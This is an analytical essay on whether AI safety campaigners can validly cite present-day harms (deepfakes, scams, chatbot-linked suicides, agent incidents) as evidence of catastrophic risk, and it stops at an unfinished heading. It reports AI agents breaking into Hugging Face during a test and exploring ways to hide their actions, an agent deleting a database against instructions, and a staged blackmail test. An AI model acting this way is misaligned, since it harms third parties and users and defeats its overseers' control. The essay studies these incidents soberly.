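# Using present-day AI harms as evidence of catastrophic risk

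## What campaigners try to do with present-day AI harms

Since 2023, several groups have campaigned for governments to slow or stop work on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) because they believe it could kill much or all of humanity. They often argue from damage that AI has already done, such as faked sexual images, frauds, suicides that followed long conversations with a chatbot, and software that broke into computers its makers never meant it to touch. People disagree about whether such cases support the larger warning and whether they persuade anyone of it, and a case can do one without the other.

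Campaigners turn to present-day harms because an AI catastrophe has not happened, so they have no victims, photographs or court records of one to show. Anti-nuclear campaigners after 1986 could point to Chernobyl, with its empty city and disputed death toll. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a writer from Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says that AI's dangers feel too abstract or too distant, and that the cause has lacked a "trigger event" such as Chernobyl or the murder of George Floyd. In a 2026 forum post, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a sympathiser similarly describes watching the graphs of AI's abilities go up without feeling anything, and remarks that "nothing has really happened… yet".

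In place of the missing event, campaigners use expert opinion, analogies and harms that already exist. *Talking to friends and the public*, by the campaign group ControlAI, offers quotes to use, including an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. It also compares AI to a nuclear reactor, to which nobody can add basic safety features once it is running. The Social Change Lab writer wants a movement to link existing harms, such as wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms, to insiders' warnings about the end of humanity.

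Such a case is easy to distort. The same writer says that outcry over the arrest of Robert Williams forced San Francisco to ban facial recognition software. Police arrested Williams, a Black man from Detroit, after the software misidentified him. But that was in January 2020, and San Francisco had passed its ban in May 2019.

### The catastrophe claim and the people who make it

*Catastrophic risk* is the possibility that AI causes death or disruption on the scale of a whole society or more. It includes *extinction risk*, the possibility that humanity dies out. People could use AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance by designing a pathogen, but these campaigners put most stress on *loss of control*, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes.

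*AI safety advocates* campaign mainly to prevent such a catastrophe. *AI ethics advocates* campaign mainly against discrimination, exploitation, surveillance and other *present harms*, meaning damage that AI systems have already done, or helped to do, to identifiable people or organisations. Many people care about both, so the labels describe only where they focus their effort. The two groups argued publicly in 2023, when ethics advocates objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already hurting.

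Four safety groups matter most in this section. PauseAI is a federation of mostly volunteer groups that wants an international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. It is present in more than fifteen countries and has run on under $600,000 since 2023, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. PauseAI US is a separate organisation. ControlAI wants states to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligent AI. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the best-known open letter of 2023. The Seismic Foundation studies what the public thinks about AI and produces publicity meant to raise the *salience* of AI's risks, or how high people rank them among the problems they care about.

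ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* argues that companies are racing to build AI vastly more capable than any person, company or country, and that today's systems are already highly capable and improving rapidly. It then argues that people may lose control of later systems, and that a superintelligence out of control could overpower humanity and wipe it out. These last two steps concern machines that do not exist yet. PauseAI's *FAQ* concedes that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is not going to kill everyone. It says that current models are not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably won't be either. A chatbot's part in one person's death is therefore not a small-scale version of the predicted disaster, and campaigners need a further argument to connect the two.

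Experts disagree about how likely the disaster is. PauseAI cites surveys in which AI researchers in general gave very bad outcomes a mean probability of about 14 per cent and a median of 5 per cent, while AI safety specialists gave estimates from 2 to 97 per cent. It acknowledges that selection may bias the two groups in opposite directions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reporting on a fellowship for online creators who warn about AI, wrote that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Both accounts can be true, since a researcher can think there is a 5 per cent chance of eventual disaster without thinking it is imminent.

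### Four kinds of case

A *deepfake* is an AI-made image, audio recording or video that imitates a real person without consent. In January 2024, deepfake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. Scammers often use the same technique. Around the same time, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were deepfakes. A third kind of harm is deaths linked to chatbots. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, and his parents blame OpenAI. The last kind involves *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database even though he had told it not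 to change anything.

These cases entered safety campaigning gradually:

- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute publishes *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Propaganda and lost jobs appear in it beside loss of control.
- **May 2023.** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, leaves Google to warn about it. A handful of people hold PauseAI's first protest. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, publishes a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, over the signatures of leading scientists and company heads.
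- **Early 2024.** ControlAI campaigns for a ban on deepfakes.
- **October 2024 and August 2025.** A Florida mother sues the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide; ten months later Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI.
- **February 2026.** About 300 people march past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. *One year of PauseAI UK* lists among the organisers Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with existing harms.
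- **July 2026.** OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI publishes its own account in August.

The 2023 appeals relied on the prominence of their signatories. AI ethics advocates had already been working with victims for years, as the Williams case shows, and safety advocates began doing so later.

### Evidence or attention

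A campaigner can use a present-day harm as evidence that AI poses a catastrophic risk, or just to get people to listen to that claim. If she uses it only to get people to listen, she has to support the claim some other way.

Campaigners use present-day AI harms both as evidence of catastrophic risk and to win attention for that claim. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence about whether developers can keep capable agents within bounds. Anyone can contest it by asking what instructions the agents had, how artificial the test was, and whether a stronger system would behave the same way. How an audience feels about the break-in doesn't affect its value as evidence. A faked nude of a schoolgirl may hold an audience's attention better than anything else a speaker has, but it is almost no evidence about whether machines could escape control, because the software did what a malicious person asked.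 Argument can settle whether a case is good evidence, but somebody has to measure an audience's response to find out whether the case wins attention for the catastrophe claim.

Campaigners go wrong when they use a death to gain attention and then talk as if it had proved the forecast. Critics have noticed this. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, writes in *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* that when opponents of AI make an argument, he asks whether they hold a consistent position or are promoting whatever will sway the public that week. This is a little unfair to anyone who sincerely believes that all the harms have one cause. But campaigners will find it harder to answer Ng's proposed remedy, which is to limit the applications that hurt people and let development continue. That remedy fits most deepfake cases at least as well as a pause in development does.

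### Bridging, transfer and diversion

Campaigners engage in *bridging* when they use a present harm as a reason to take catastrophic risk seriously. They hope this leads to *transfer*, where concern about the harm becomes concern about catastrophe, but fear it will lead to *diversion*, where attention, recruits or laws focus on the present harm and not on catastrophe.

Suppose a mother hears at a school meeting about deepfaked pictures of pupils. The speaker bridges by adding that the companies behind the image generators are racing to build systems nobody knows how to control. The result is transfer if she goes home worried about those systems, or diversion if she joins a campaign for a law against sexual deepfakes and never thinks about superintelligence again. An AI ethics advocate would call that diversion a success. She may also do nothing, which is probably the most common result and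 the easiest to overlook.

Even after transfer, a person is still some way from *mobilisation*, which means acting on a concern by signing, writing, donating or protesting. In a comment under da Rui and Fournes's post, a PauseAI Australia volunteer recalls meeting a politician's staffer who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys at the time found that four fifths of the public were concerned about its downsides. The volunteer concluded that concern and outreach are different things.

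### What the guidance tells speakers to do

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises readers to avoid hyperbole and point to real incidents, such as frauds in which deepfakes tricked executives, AIs that blackmailed humans, and ChatGPT encouraging a teenager to kill himself. It says that it is then "a small step" to the stakes of far more capable systems. Nearly all the disagreement is about that step. The incidents also differ more than the list suggests. The frauds cost real companies money, and a family alleges in court that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide, but the best-known blackmail took place in a test that Anthropic staged around an invented company and had no victim.

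The Center for AI Safety also recommends a gentler method: asking what worries the listener and translating it into a worry about catastrophic risk. Worry about bias becomes worry that AI will not learn what people want it to learn, and worry about unemployment becomes worry about humanity losing control over its own affairs. The translation of bias is reasonable, since in both cases a system has picked up something its makers did not intend. Unemployment translates badly, because a clerk who loses her job to software has lost control of her life to an employer who still controls the software.

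PauseAI's *Communication Strategy*, as worded in November 2025, lists "Existing AI harms will get worse" fourth among six narratives for speakers to push. Under that heading, it lists deepfakes, job loss, surveillance, misinformation and polarisation, asks speakers to acknowledge that AI already does harm, and argues that development must pause because more powerful AI will do more harm. This argument has fewer steps than the Center's. It moves from present harms to worse ones and then to a pause without relying on loss of control, so someone could accept all of it and still think extinction a fantasy. PauseAI seems content with that, since it counts "diversity in risks, uniformity in desires" among its values and welcomes anyone who wants the pause, whatever they fear.

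PauseAI's newer playbook for spokespeople, in circulation by June 2026, sets out the minimum every representative must be able to explain. PauseAI wants speakers to start with what people already see, such as AI writing emails, generating images and replacing customer service jobs, rather than science fiction, and then say, "And this is just the beginning." The next messages are that AI is improving fast, that there may be less than a decade left, and that nobody knows how to make it safe.

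The advice did change, though more in its order and material than in its doctrine. Of the three opening examples, only the lost jobs are a harm. The other two are things AI can do, and the speaker extrapolates from the power of the systems, whereas the older text extrapolated from the damage. The new approach is easier to defend because it blames nobody for a death, but it also leaves the speaker without a victim to point to, which was the original difficulty. The older guidance also forbids speakers to say that human-level AI will arrive in a given number of years, while the playbook has them cite researchers and company heads who expect it within ten. PauseAI's *Core Positions*, the list of ten claims behind the playbook, treats present harms as secondary. It calls disinformation, bias and job displacement "genuine", but says that addressing only today's harms would be "a fundamental error".

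Some safety advocates would warn about catastrophic risk directly, without starting from present-day harms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, has warned of extinction for two decades. Its *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) urges people to say what they actually believe about the danger, loudly and often. It argues that listeners take their cue from whether the speaker seems embarrassed.

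PauseAI has built whole campaigns around using present-day harms to introduce people to catastrophic risk. Its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses employment worries as what da Rui and Fournes, who help lead the organisation, call "an accessible entry point" to catastrophic risk. On the campaign page, PauseAI says that this "is not a campaign to save any one job". The French chapter reports more than seventy testimonies, an estimated thousand or more emails to decision-makers, and demonstrations in three cities. These figures show that the campaign mobilised people, but not what the people who wrote the emails were worried about.

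The report of the London march has the same gap. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who had come because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. The organisers give no count, and a person can want a pause because of deepfakes, which PauseAI's values allow for. In another comment under the post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. When somebody raises data centre construction, the Australian group sticks to the facts and then brings the conversation back to extinction.

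## Working out what a present harm shows about catastrophe

Suppose villagers accuse a factory of polluting their well. A chemist finds solvent in the water and matches it to the factory's drains. The villagers have shown the very harm they complained of, and anyone who doubts them has to dispute the sample or the match.

An AI safety advocate can point to a defrauded company, a bereaved family or a hacked server, but none of these is the catastrophe she warns about. At most, such a case is a sign that catastrophe may follow, as a tremor can be a sign of an eruption. Many volcanoes rumble for years without erupting.

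### Testing whether a case is evidence

A case is evidence for a claim only so far as the case is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of new evidence, makes the test exact. In its odds form it reads:

> odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the case if the claim is true ÷ chance of the case if the claim is false)

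Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a belief of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio of 2 doubles the odds.

Suppose a listener gives a 5 per cent chance to the claim that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, and then reads about a deepfake scam. (All the figures in these examples are invented.) If AI is heading for catastrophe, scams like this were almost bound to have happened by now, so she puts their chance at 0.99. If it isn't, she still puts their chance at 0.97, because swindlers take up any cheap tool for imitating people. The ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02, which raises her belief from 5 per cent to about 5.1 per cent. The scam is therefore almost no evidence of catastrophe, even though it may have ruined somebody.

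Now she reads about an AI agent that got round its developer's restrictions. She thinks this had a 0.8 chance of happening if the catastrophe claim is true and a 0.4 chance if it is false. The ratio is 2, so her odds of 1 to 19 become 2 to 19. Her probability rises from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent, and she still thinks the claim is very likely false.

The result depends mostly on the 0.4. A sceptic who thinks careless companies would have produced such an incident anyway might put it at 0.7, and the incident would then raise his estimate only from 5 per cent to about 5.7 per cent. Describing the incident more vividly doesn't change that probability, so a campaigner would do better to look for details that carelessness doesn't explain. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, for instance, reports that some of OpenAI's agents explored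 ways to conceal parts of what they were doing. A badly isolated network explains how agents got out, but not why they would hide anything.

By the same rule, if an agent incident raises the listener's estimate, a long period without one should lower it. On her figures, the chance of no incident is 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, so the absence of incidents would lower her estimate from 5 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. This makes the rule a fair check on sincerity, since a campaigner who would have stayed just as worried without any incidents should not cite them as evidence.

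### Why ten incidents are not ten separate proofs

Applying the ratio again for every new incident clearly leads to a wrong answer. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, which would take the listener who began at 5 per cent to 98 per cent sure of catastrophe.

Multiplying like this assumes that the incidents are independent once we settle whether the catastrophe claim is true, so that learning of one doesn't change the chance we give the next. Similar incidents rarely meet this condition, because several may come from the same company, the same generation of models or the same insecure test environment. Once one agent has found a way out of a test environment, others will probably use it whether or not AI is heading for catastrophe. If the second incident has a 0.95 chance when the claim is true and a 0.9 chance when it is false, hearing about it raises the listener's probability for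 the claim from 9.5 per cent to 10. If the other eight each had the same effect, which is a generous assumption, she would finish just under 15 per cent.

The number of known incidents also depends on who is looking for them. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed six more instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour while announcing a new system for disclosing them. Some of the increase after such an announcement comes from greater disclosure. An incident at a different developer, with a different kind of model, in ordinary commercial use, would be stronger evidence than several repeats, because any explanation used to dismiss the first incident probably wouldn't apply to it.

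### The links in the catastrophe claim

"AI will cause a catastrophe" is too large a claim for any single case to bear on all of it. In its loss-of-control form it depends on at least four things:

- Developers release systems they cannot reliably control.
- Those systems act against instructions.
- The systems' abilities suffice for vast damage.
- Institutions respond too late.

All four links have to hold. If each had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it (again an invented figure), the chance of all four holding would be a little over 6 per cent. If a present-day case made any one link certain, that would rise only to 12.5 per cent, so catastrophe would still be improbable.

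*Here Comes 'Death by AI'* (McGee, 2026), a column published within days of OpenAI's first disclosure about Hugging Face, moves from an agent that hacked a company for test answers to an agent that kills a human who is in its way. McGee grants that, aside from military uses and suicides, "death by AI" isn't really a thing yet. The hack shows that a system went beyond its task, but not that it had the means to kill anyone or that nobody would have stopped it.

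The table below rates how strongly each kind of case supports each link. The ratings are judgements, and an unusually well-documented case could deserve a higher rating.

| Kind of case | Developers release systems they cannot reliably control | Systems act against instructions | Abilities suffice for vast damage | Institutions respond too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Weak: developers failed to stop foreseeable misuse | None: the software did what its user asked | None | Moderate, where victims had to wait for a law |
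| Scams | Weak, for the same reason | None | Weak: imitation becomes cheap, but losses stay limited | Weak: fraud was already a crime |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | Moderate, if the allegations hold up | Weak: replies may break the developer's rules without defying the user | None | Moderate |
| AI agent incidents | Moderate for a product on sale, weak for an internal test | Strong | Weak to moderate: the hacking is real, the damage so far small | Weak: too recent to tell |

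Agent incidents can be weaker evidence about released products than a campaigner might expect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, running under reduced safeguards. The break-in is good evidence that OpenAI failed to contain a system it ran, but poor evidence about the products it sells. Replit's agent, which deleted a database, did far less damage but is better evidence about released products because customers were using it.

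No present harm can strongly support the claim that AI could cause vast damage, because a case that proved it would already be a catastrophe. Support has to come from measurements of what AI systems can do and forecasts of what they will be able to do. A speaker who has described a victim's case at length still has to argue for this claim separately.

The link about institutions, by contrast, is easy to overrate. A law against sexual deepfakes that arrives two years late doesn't help the first victims, but it may protect later ones. The catastrophe claim depends on a failure that leaves no later chance to act. Stronger evidence for the link comes from people who reject the rest of the argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call the US government's record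 on preparing for AI risks underwhelming. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the argument support.

### The "normal technology" objection

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the most developed case against reading present harms as warnings of catastrophe, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change most of economic life, but over decades, and as a tool that people and organisations keep under control. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that existential threats are a valid worry, but that many bottlenecks stand between a more capable AI and effects on that scale.

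On this view, the four kinds of case are examples of misuse and poor product safety, both of which societies have long experience with. For example, a fraudster might use a language model to read employees' public profiles and write them persuasive emails. No single request is malicious, and nothing in the requests shows whether the emails are for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, in email filters, browser protections and staff training. A successful scam is then better evidence about a company's payment checks than about the future of AI.

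They treat unsafe products as an equally old problem. American garment makers, meatpackers and steamboat operators all competed by cutting corners on safety while other people bore the consequences, until regulation made the companies bear them. They argue that in self-driving cars, the market helped discourage this behaviour. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive approach and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

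That leaves systems that act against their makers' wishes, the case that matters most to AI safety advocates. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from this source a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show that it is. They compare it to the 2 per cent chance astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different, because no amount of research can reveal in advance whether the war will happen.

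Narayanan and Kapoor also expect bad behaviour to surface while the stakes are low. In their example, a robot sent to get paperclips "as quickly as possible" might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. An agent incident is roughly what the normal view predicts, so in terms of Bayes' rule, they are arguing that the listener's 0.4 should be much higher.

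*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology that September, makes the same case about the 2026 incidents. It treats them as primarily a security problem and argues that known methods of *control*, meaning restrictions placed around a system rather than changes to the system itself, would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It also argues that the incidents fit its view of AI as a gradual technology, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

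For deepfakes and scams this objection is close to decisive, because it explains the cases fully without the catastrophe claim. It is weaker for agents. The paperclip robot was supposed to fail somewhere harmless, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during the test itself, to a company that had not agreed to take part. Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They now say that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. The admission is to their credit, but because they expected those precautions, an incident caused by missing precautions is at most a partial success for their view.

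Their main reason for expecting slow effects, that organisations adopt technology slowly, does not apply here either. They point out in their essay on government intervention that an attacker can do harm with a technology before organisations adopt it. The same must be true of an agent that breaks out of a laboratory.

They would still ask campaigners what follows from a present harm. In that essay they describe interventions as more "extraordinary" the more they restrict people because of anticipated harm, burden those who did not cause it, or bypass normal government. A pause in AI development would restrict companies because of anticipated harm. A present harm is no longer merely anticipated, but citing one does not by itself justify a pause, because Ng's remedy of limiting the harmful application is still available. The campaigner also needs to connect the harm to AI development as a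 whole.

### Whether small and large failures share a cause

AI safety advocates can reply that two conditions behind today's small failures would also be behind a large one. Competition pushes companies to release systems before they are ready, and training produces systems whose inner workings even their makers cannot interpret. Regulating one product at a time does not remove either condition.

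Arguing that a present harm and a possible catastrophe share a cause is better than simply extrapolating from small harms to big ones. Flickering lights, for example, suggest bad wiring, which can also burn the house down. Electricians know roughly how often bad wiring does this because houses have burned. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, so a shared cause can explain why a catastrophe might happen but not how likely it is.

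Opaque training also doesn't explain all four kinds of case. It plausibly explains agents that break out of tests and chatbots that go wrong in long conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give examples of developers failing to foresee what their systems would do. Microsoft apparently did not expect people to talk to an early version of its Bing chatbot for more than a handful of turns, and in longer conversations it behaved erratically. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing but then missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In deepfakes and scams, however, the tool works as its user intends, and fully understanding its internals would not change that.

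Competitive pressure can explain more of the cases, but it is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because garment and steamboat makers faced it too and the outcome was safety law. Whether AI will go the same way depends partly on whether people can trace a harm to its source. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars, where people can fairly clearly trace a crash to the product, with social media, where researchers still argue about who caused what and regulators have been slow. The Hugging Face break-in resembles a car crash, because investigators could follow what the agents did. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is more like the social media cases, and a court may have to decide how much the chatbot contributed.

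The remaining disagreement is mostly about future systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts AI's development, disputes, among other things, the claims that superintelligence is close to impossible and that control is enough without *alignment*, which means making the system itself pursue the right goals or at least behave as if it did. The fact that a known restriction would have stopped the July break-in largely answers the concern about catastrophe unless agents become far more capable than the people guarding them, in which case it offers little reassurance.

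Future incidents could help to settle this. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they say that whether public anger changes how companies behave is a test of their own view. If incidents became rarer and milder under liability while agents grew more capable, competition and opacity would look manageable. If serious incidents continued at companies that had applied every known restriction, the security explanation would look doubtful. A campaigner who relies on the common cause should be able to say beforehand which result would change her mind.

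### Harms that add up to the catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a present harm may be part of a catastrophe rather than just a possible sign of a separate, later one. On the usual view, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligent system causes disaster in one abrupt event. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

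Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers get in through household devices, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe anything they hear, governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, all without a superintelligence.

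The philosopher Adam Bales sets out the steps of a similar argument more explicitly. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides it into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum, and the total will cause or constitute a catastrophe. Most of the work falls on the interaction. Bales argues that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the others, and gives four ways in which this could happen:

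- Unemployment and inequality breed unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in Britain's health service.
- Rich people insulate themselves from the damage and lose their reason to act on it.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong.

From there Bales sees three routes to catastrophe. Power could become permanently concentrated in a few hands, or competing groups could hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody is in control. AI could also take over, which a weakened society would be less able to stop. So someone can hold this view and also fear superintelligence. Bales counts any permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential as a catastrophe, including extinction and endless dictatorship.

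The evidence for all this is thin, as both philosophers partly acknowledge. Bales claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate. He sets aside AI's benefits and any interactions that would reduce harm, such as a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation, and he notes that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed. Covid did show how fast trouble spreads, but societies survived it, and the dispute is about whether they would survive. She also says that treating social and existential risks as separate is "epistemically unsound", which is too strong for an argument that rests on a thought experiment and has not yet been tested with the simulations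 she recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share her concern with social harms, think these harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

If the accumulative view is right, though, bridging becomes a different argument, because the present harm is then part of the catastrophe, much as a tonne of carbon dioxide contributes to global warming. The campaigner is back in roughly the position of the villagers with the well, except that she has to show that the harm will spread and combine with other harms until the result is catastrophic. For that she needs evidence that the harm does lasting damage and interacts with other harms. A scam would count if it left people unwilling to believe a genuine phone call in an emergency, but the money lost would hardly matter.

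The ranking of cases changes too. Deepfakes and scams, which are almost worthless as signs, become some of the best evidence because they erode trust. The Hugging Face break-in adds little to the total, even though it is the best sign available. Repetition matters again, since ten similar frauds do more damage than one and may do more than ten times as much. And a law against sexual deepfakes, which looks like a distraction to people worried about superintelligence, directly removes part of the danger.

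PauseAI's narrative that existing harms will get worse comes close to this view but leaves out how the harms interact. Harms can get worse for decades while remaining separate problems. A more common mistake is to switch arguments halfway. For example, a speaker might say that deepfakes are destroying public trust and then ask for a halt to superintelligence. She has given her audience a reason to protect public trust, so they may well ask why they shouldn't start with deepfakes.

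## Using deepfakes and scams: the campaign for a ban

ControlAI, a group that fears superintelligence, started with deepfakes, and from December 2023 to June 2024 it asked governments to ban them. It wrote a policy paper, drafted bills, recruited legislators and found allies among actors and women's organisations. Enough time has passed to compare what it asked for with the laws that followed.

Deepfakes were doing real harm, and the law did little to help victims. In October 2023, more than thirty girls at a New Jersey high school learned that boys at the school had made sexual deepfakes of them. That December, Fortune (2023) reported that the United States had no federal law against making deepfake pornography of adults. In the same article, Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that victims struggled to get the police to investigate or to find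 the money to sue.

### Liability from the model maker to the user

Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, set out ControlAI's proposal. Andrea Miotti is the group's director. The paper describes a supply chain with a few companies at one end and billions of possible culprits at the other, and argues that punishing the culprits alone will never work. It wants a duty at every step:

- **Creators** would commit a crime by making or spreading a deepfake, and victims could sue them.
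- **Model developers**, who train the AI, would be liable for negligence unless they took reasonable steps to stop it producing deepfakes, showed that users could not easily get round those steps, and kept illegal material out of the training data.
- **Model providers and compute providers**, who offer the finished model or rent out the computers it runs on, would be liable unless they monitored their customers and cut off the malicious ones.

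The last duty is borrowed from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to check who their clients are. Miotti and Wasil expect that malicious users could then reach deepfake tools only through online services that can log and refuse requests. In practice, developers would have to stop releasing capable image generators for anyone to download.

This part of the plan would matter most to somebody worried about superintelligence. AI safety advocates want the same measures for the most advanced systems: proving a model safe, checking who rents large amounts of computing power, and keeping the ability to withdraw access. A government that had set up these measures for deepfakes could later apply them to those systems.

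A ban would have come late for deepfakes themselves because, as Miotti and Wasil admit, nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it. According to ASIS International's *Researchers*, the Oxford Internet Institute later found nearly 35,000 deepfake tools on a single platform, with almost 15 million downloads since 2022.

The case for a new law is weaker for scams. In January 2024, more than a hundred deepfake advertisements showing Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, circulated on social media and may have reached 400,000 people. One sent viewers to a bogus investment platform. Miotti and Wasil knew of no legal action against the group responsible, which had been caught in another deepfake scam a few months earlier. They propose to outlaw making deepfakes for financial fraud. In *Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy*, which ControlAI paid to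 place in the Scottish magazine Holyrood, Toura (2024) says that deepfakes for fraud are "perfectly legal to produce". But Britain's Fraud Act 2006 already made it a crime to make an article, including electronic data, for use in fraud, so the Sunak case looks more like a failure to enforce the law than a gap in it.

### The coalition and its achievements

In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute opened a public Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, with ControlAI among its supporters. The institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists members including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Equality Now, the children's charity Plan International, the student group Encode Justice and a Christian organisation. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* accurately describes the members as "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". One prominent supporter was the psychologist Steven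 Pinker, who has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity and could back the ban without changing his mind.

The coalition continued after ControlAI's involvement ended. In July 2024 the National Organization for Women (2024) advertised a discussion with a congressman, the actor Ashley Judd and the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy. The singer Annie Lennox joined in August, as announced in *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign* (Cumming, 2024).

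ControlAI lists among its achievements that 64 UK legislators endorse its policy. Its *Campaign Statement* names 63: 41 MPs, 11 members of the House of Lords, three members of the Scottish Parliament, five of the Northern Ireland Assembly and three of the Welsh Senedd. The 41 MPs were about 6 per cent of the House of Commons, ranging from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Miriam Cates on the Conservative right. The statement they supported is much shorter than the policy. It says that the law must hold to account those who produce deepfake technology, but it doesn't mention negligence or the companies that rent out computers, so an MP's signature is weak evidence that they had considered either.

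The next claim is that a motion in the Scottish Parliament supports ControlAI by name. The Scottish Parliament's *ControlAI Campaign* (2024) confirms that Kevin Stewart, one of the 63, lodged the motion on 29 February, two days after the paid article appeared in Holyrood. The motion repeats the whole demand, including liability for model developers. Eighteen other members of the 129-member parliament signed it, and the record shows no debate or vote. The claim is true, but readers could easily mistake a statement by nineteen politicians for a decision of the parliament.

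ControlAI also lists its draft bills for Britain and America. On the statement page, it invites an MP to introduce the British bill, but its list of achievements does not mention any MP having done so.

### How much the campaign said about extinction

The campaign said almost nothing about extinction. In the policy paper, the word appears only in the reference list, in the title of an earlier paper by the same two writers. The paper's conclusion comes a little closer, calling deepfakes one of the first clear cases in which rapid improvement in AI threatens society as a whole, and predicting more. The subject never comes up in the statement for legislators, the paid article or ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), the January post that launched the demands. On the main campaign page, the closest ControlAI comes is a line about keeping "humanity in control of deepfakes".

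The Future of Life Institute was somewhat more open. One of its policy staff published an article headlined "Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe". The danger it describes is that a deepfake destabilises democracy and national security, a catastrophe people could cause with today's tools and without losing control of a machine. In its press release about Lennox, the institute also told editors that it was best known for the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development.

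ControlAI was open about its views elsewhere. Its press list for October 2023 includes headlines about a one in four chance that AI will destroy civilisation, and another about voters who wanted both a deepfake ban and a limit on how intelligent AI may become. From January 2024 the list shifts to deepfakes. A legislator would have learned what the group feared by searching for its name, but not by reading the campaign material.

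ControlAI argued against deepfakes because of the harm they do, and left any connection to catastrophe for later. The campaign could therefore help against superintelligence only through the contacts it made or through laws that applied to AI developers.

### Tracing two percentages

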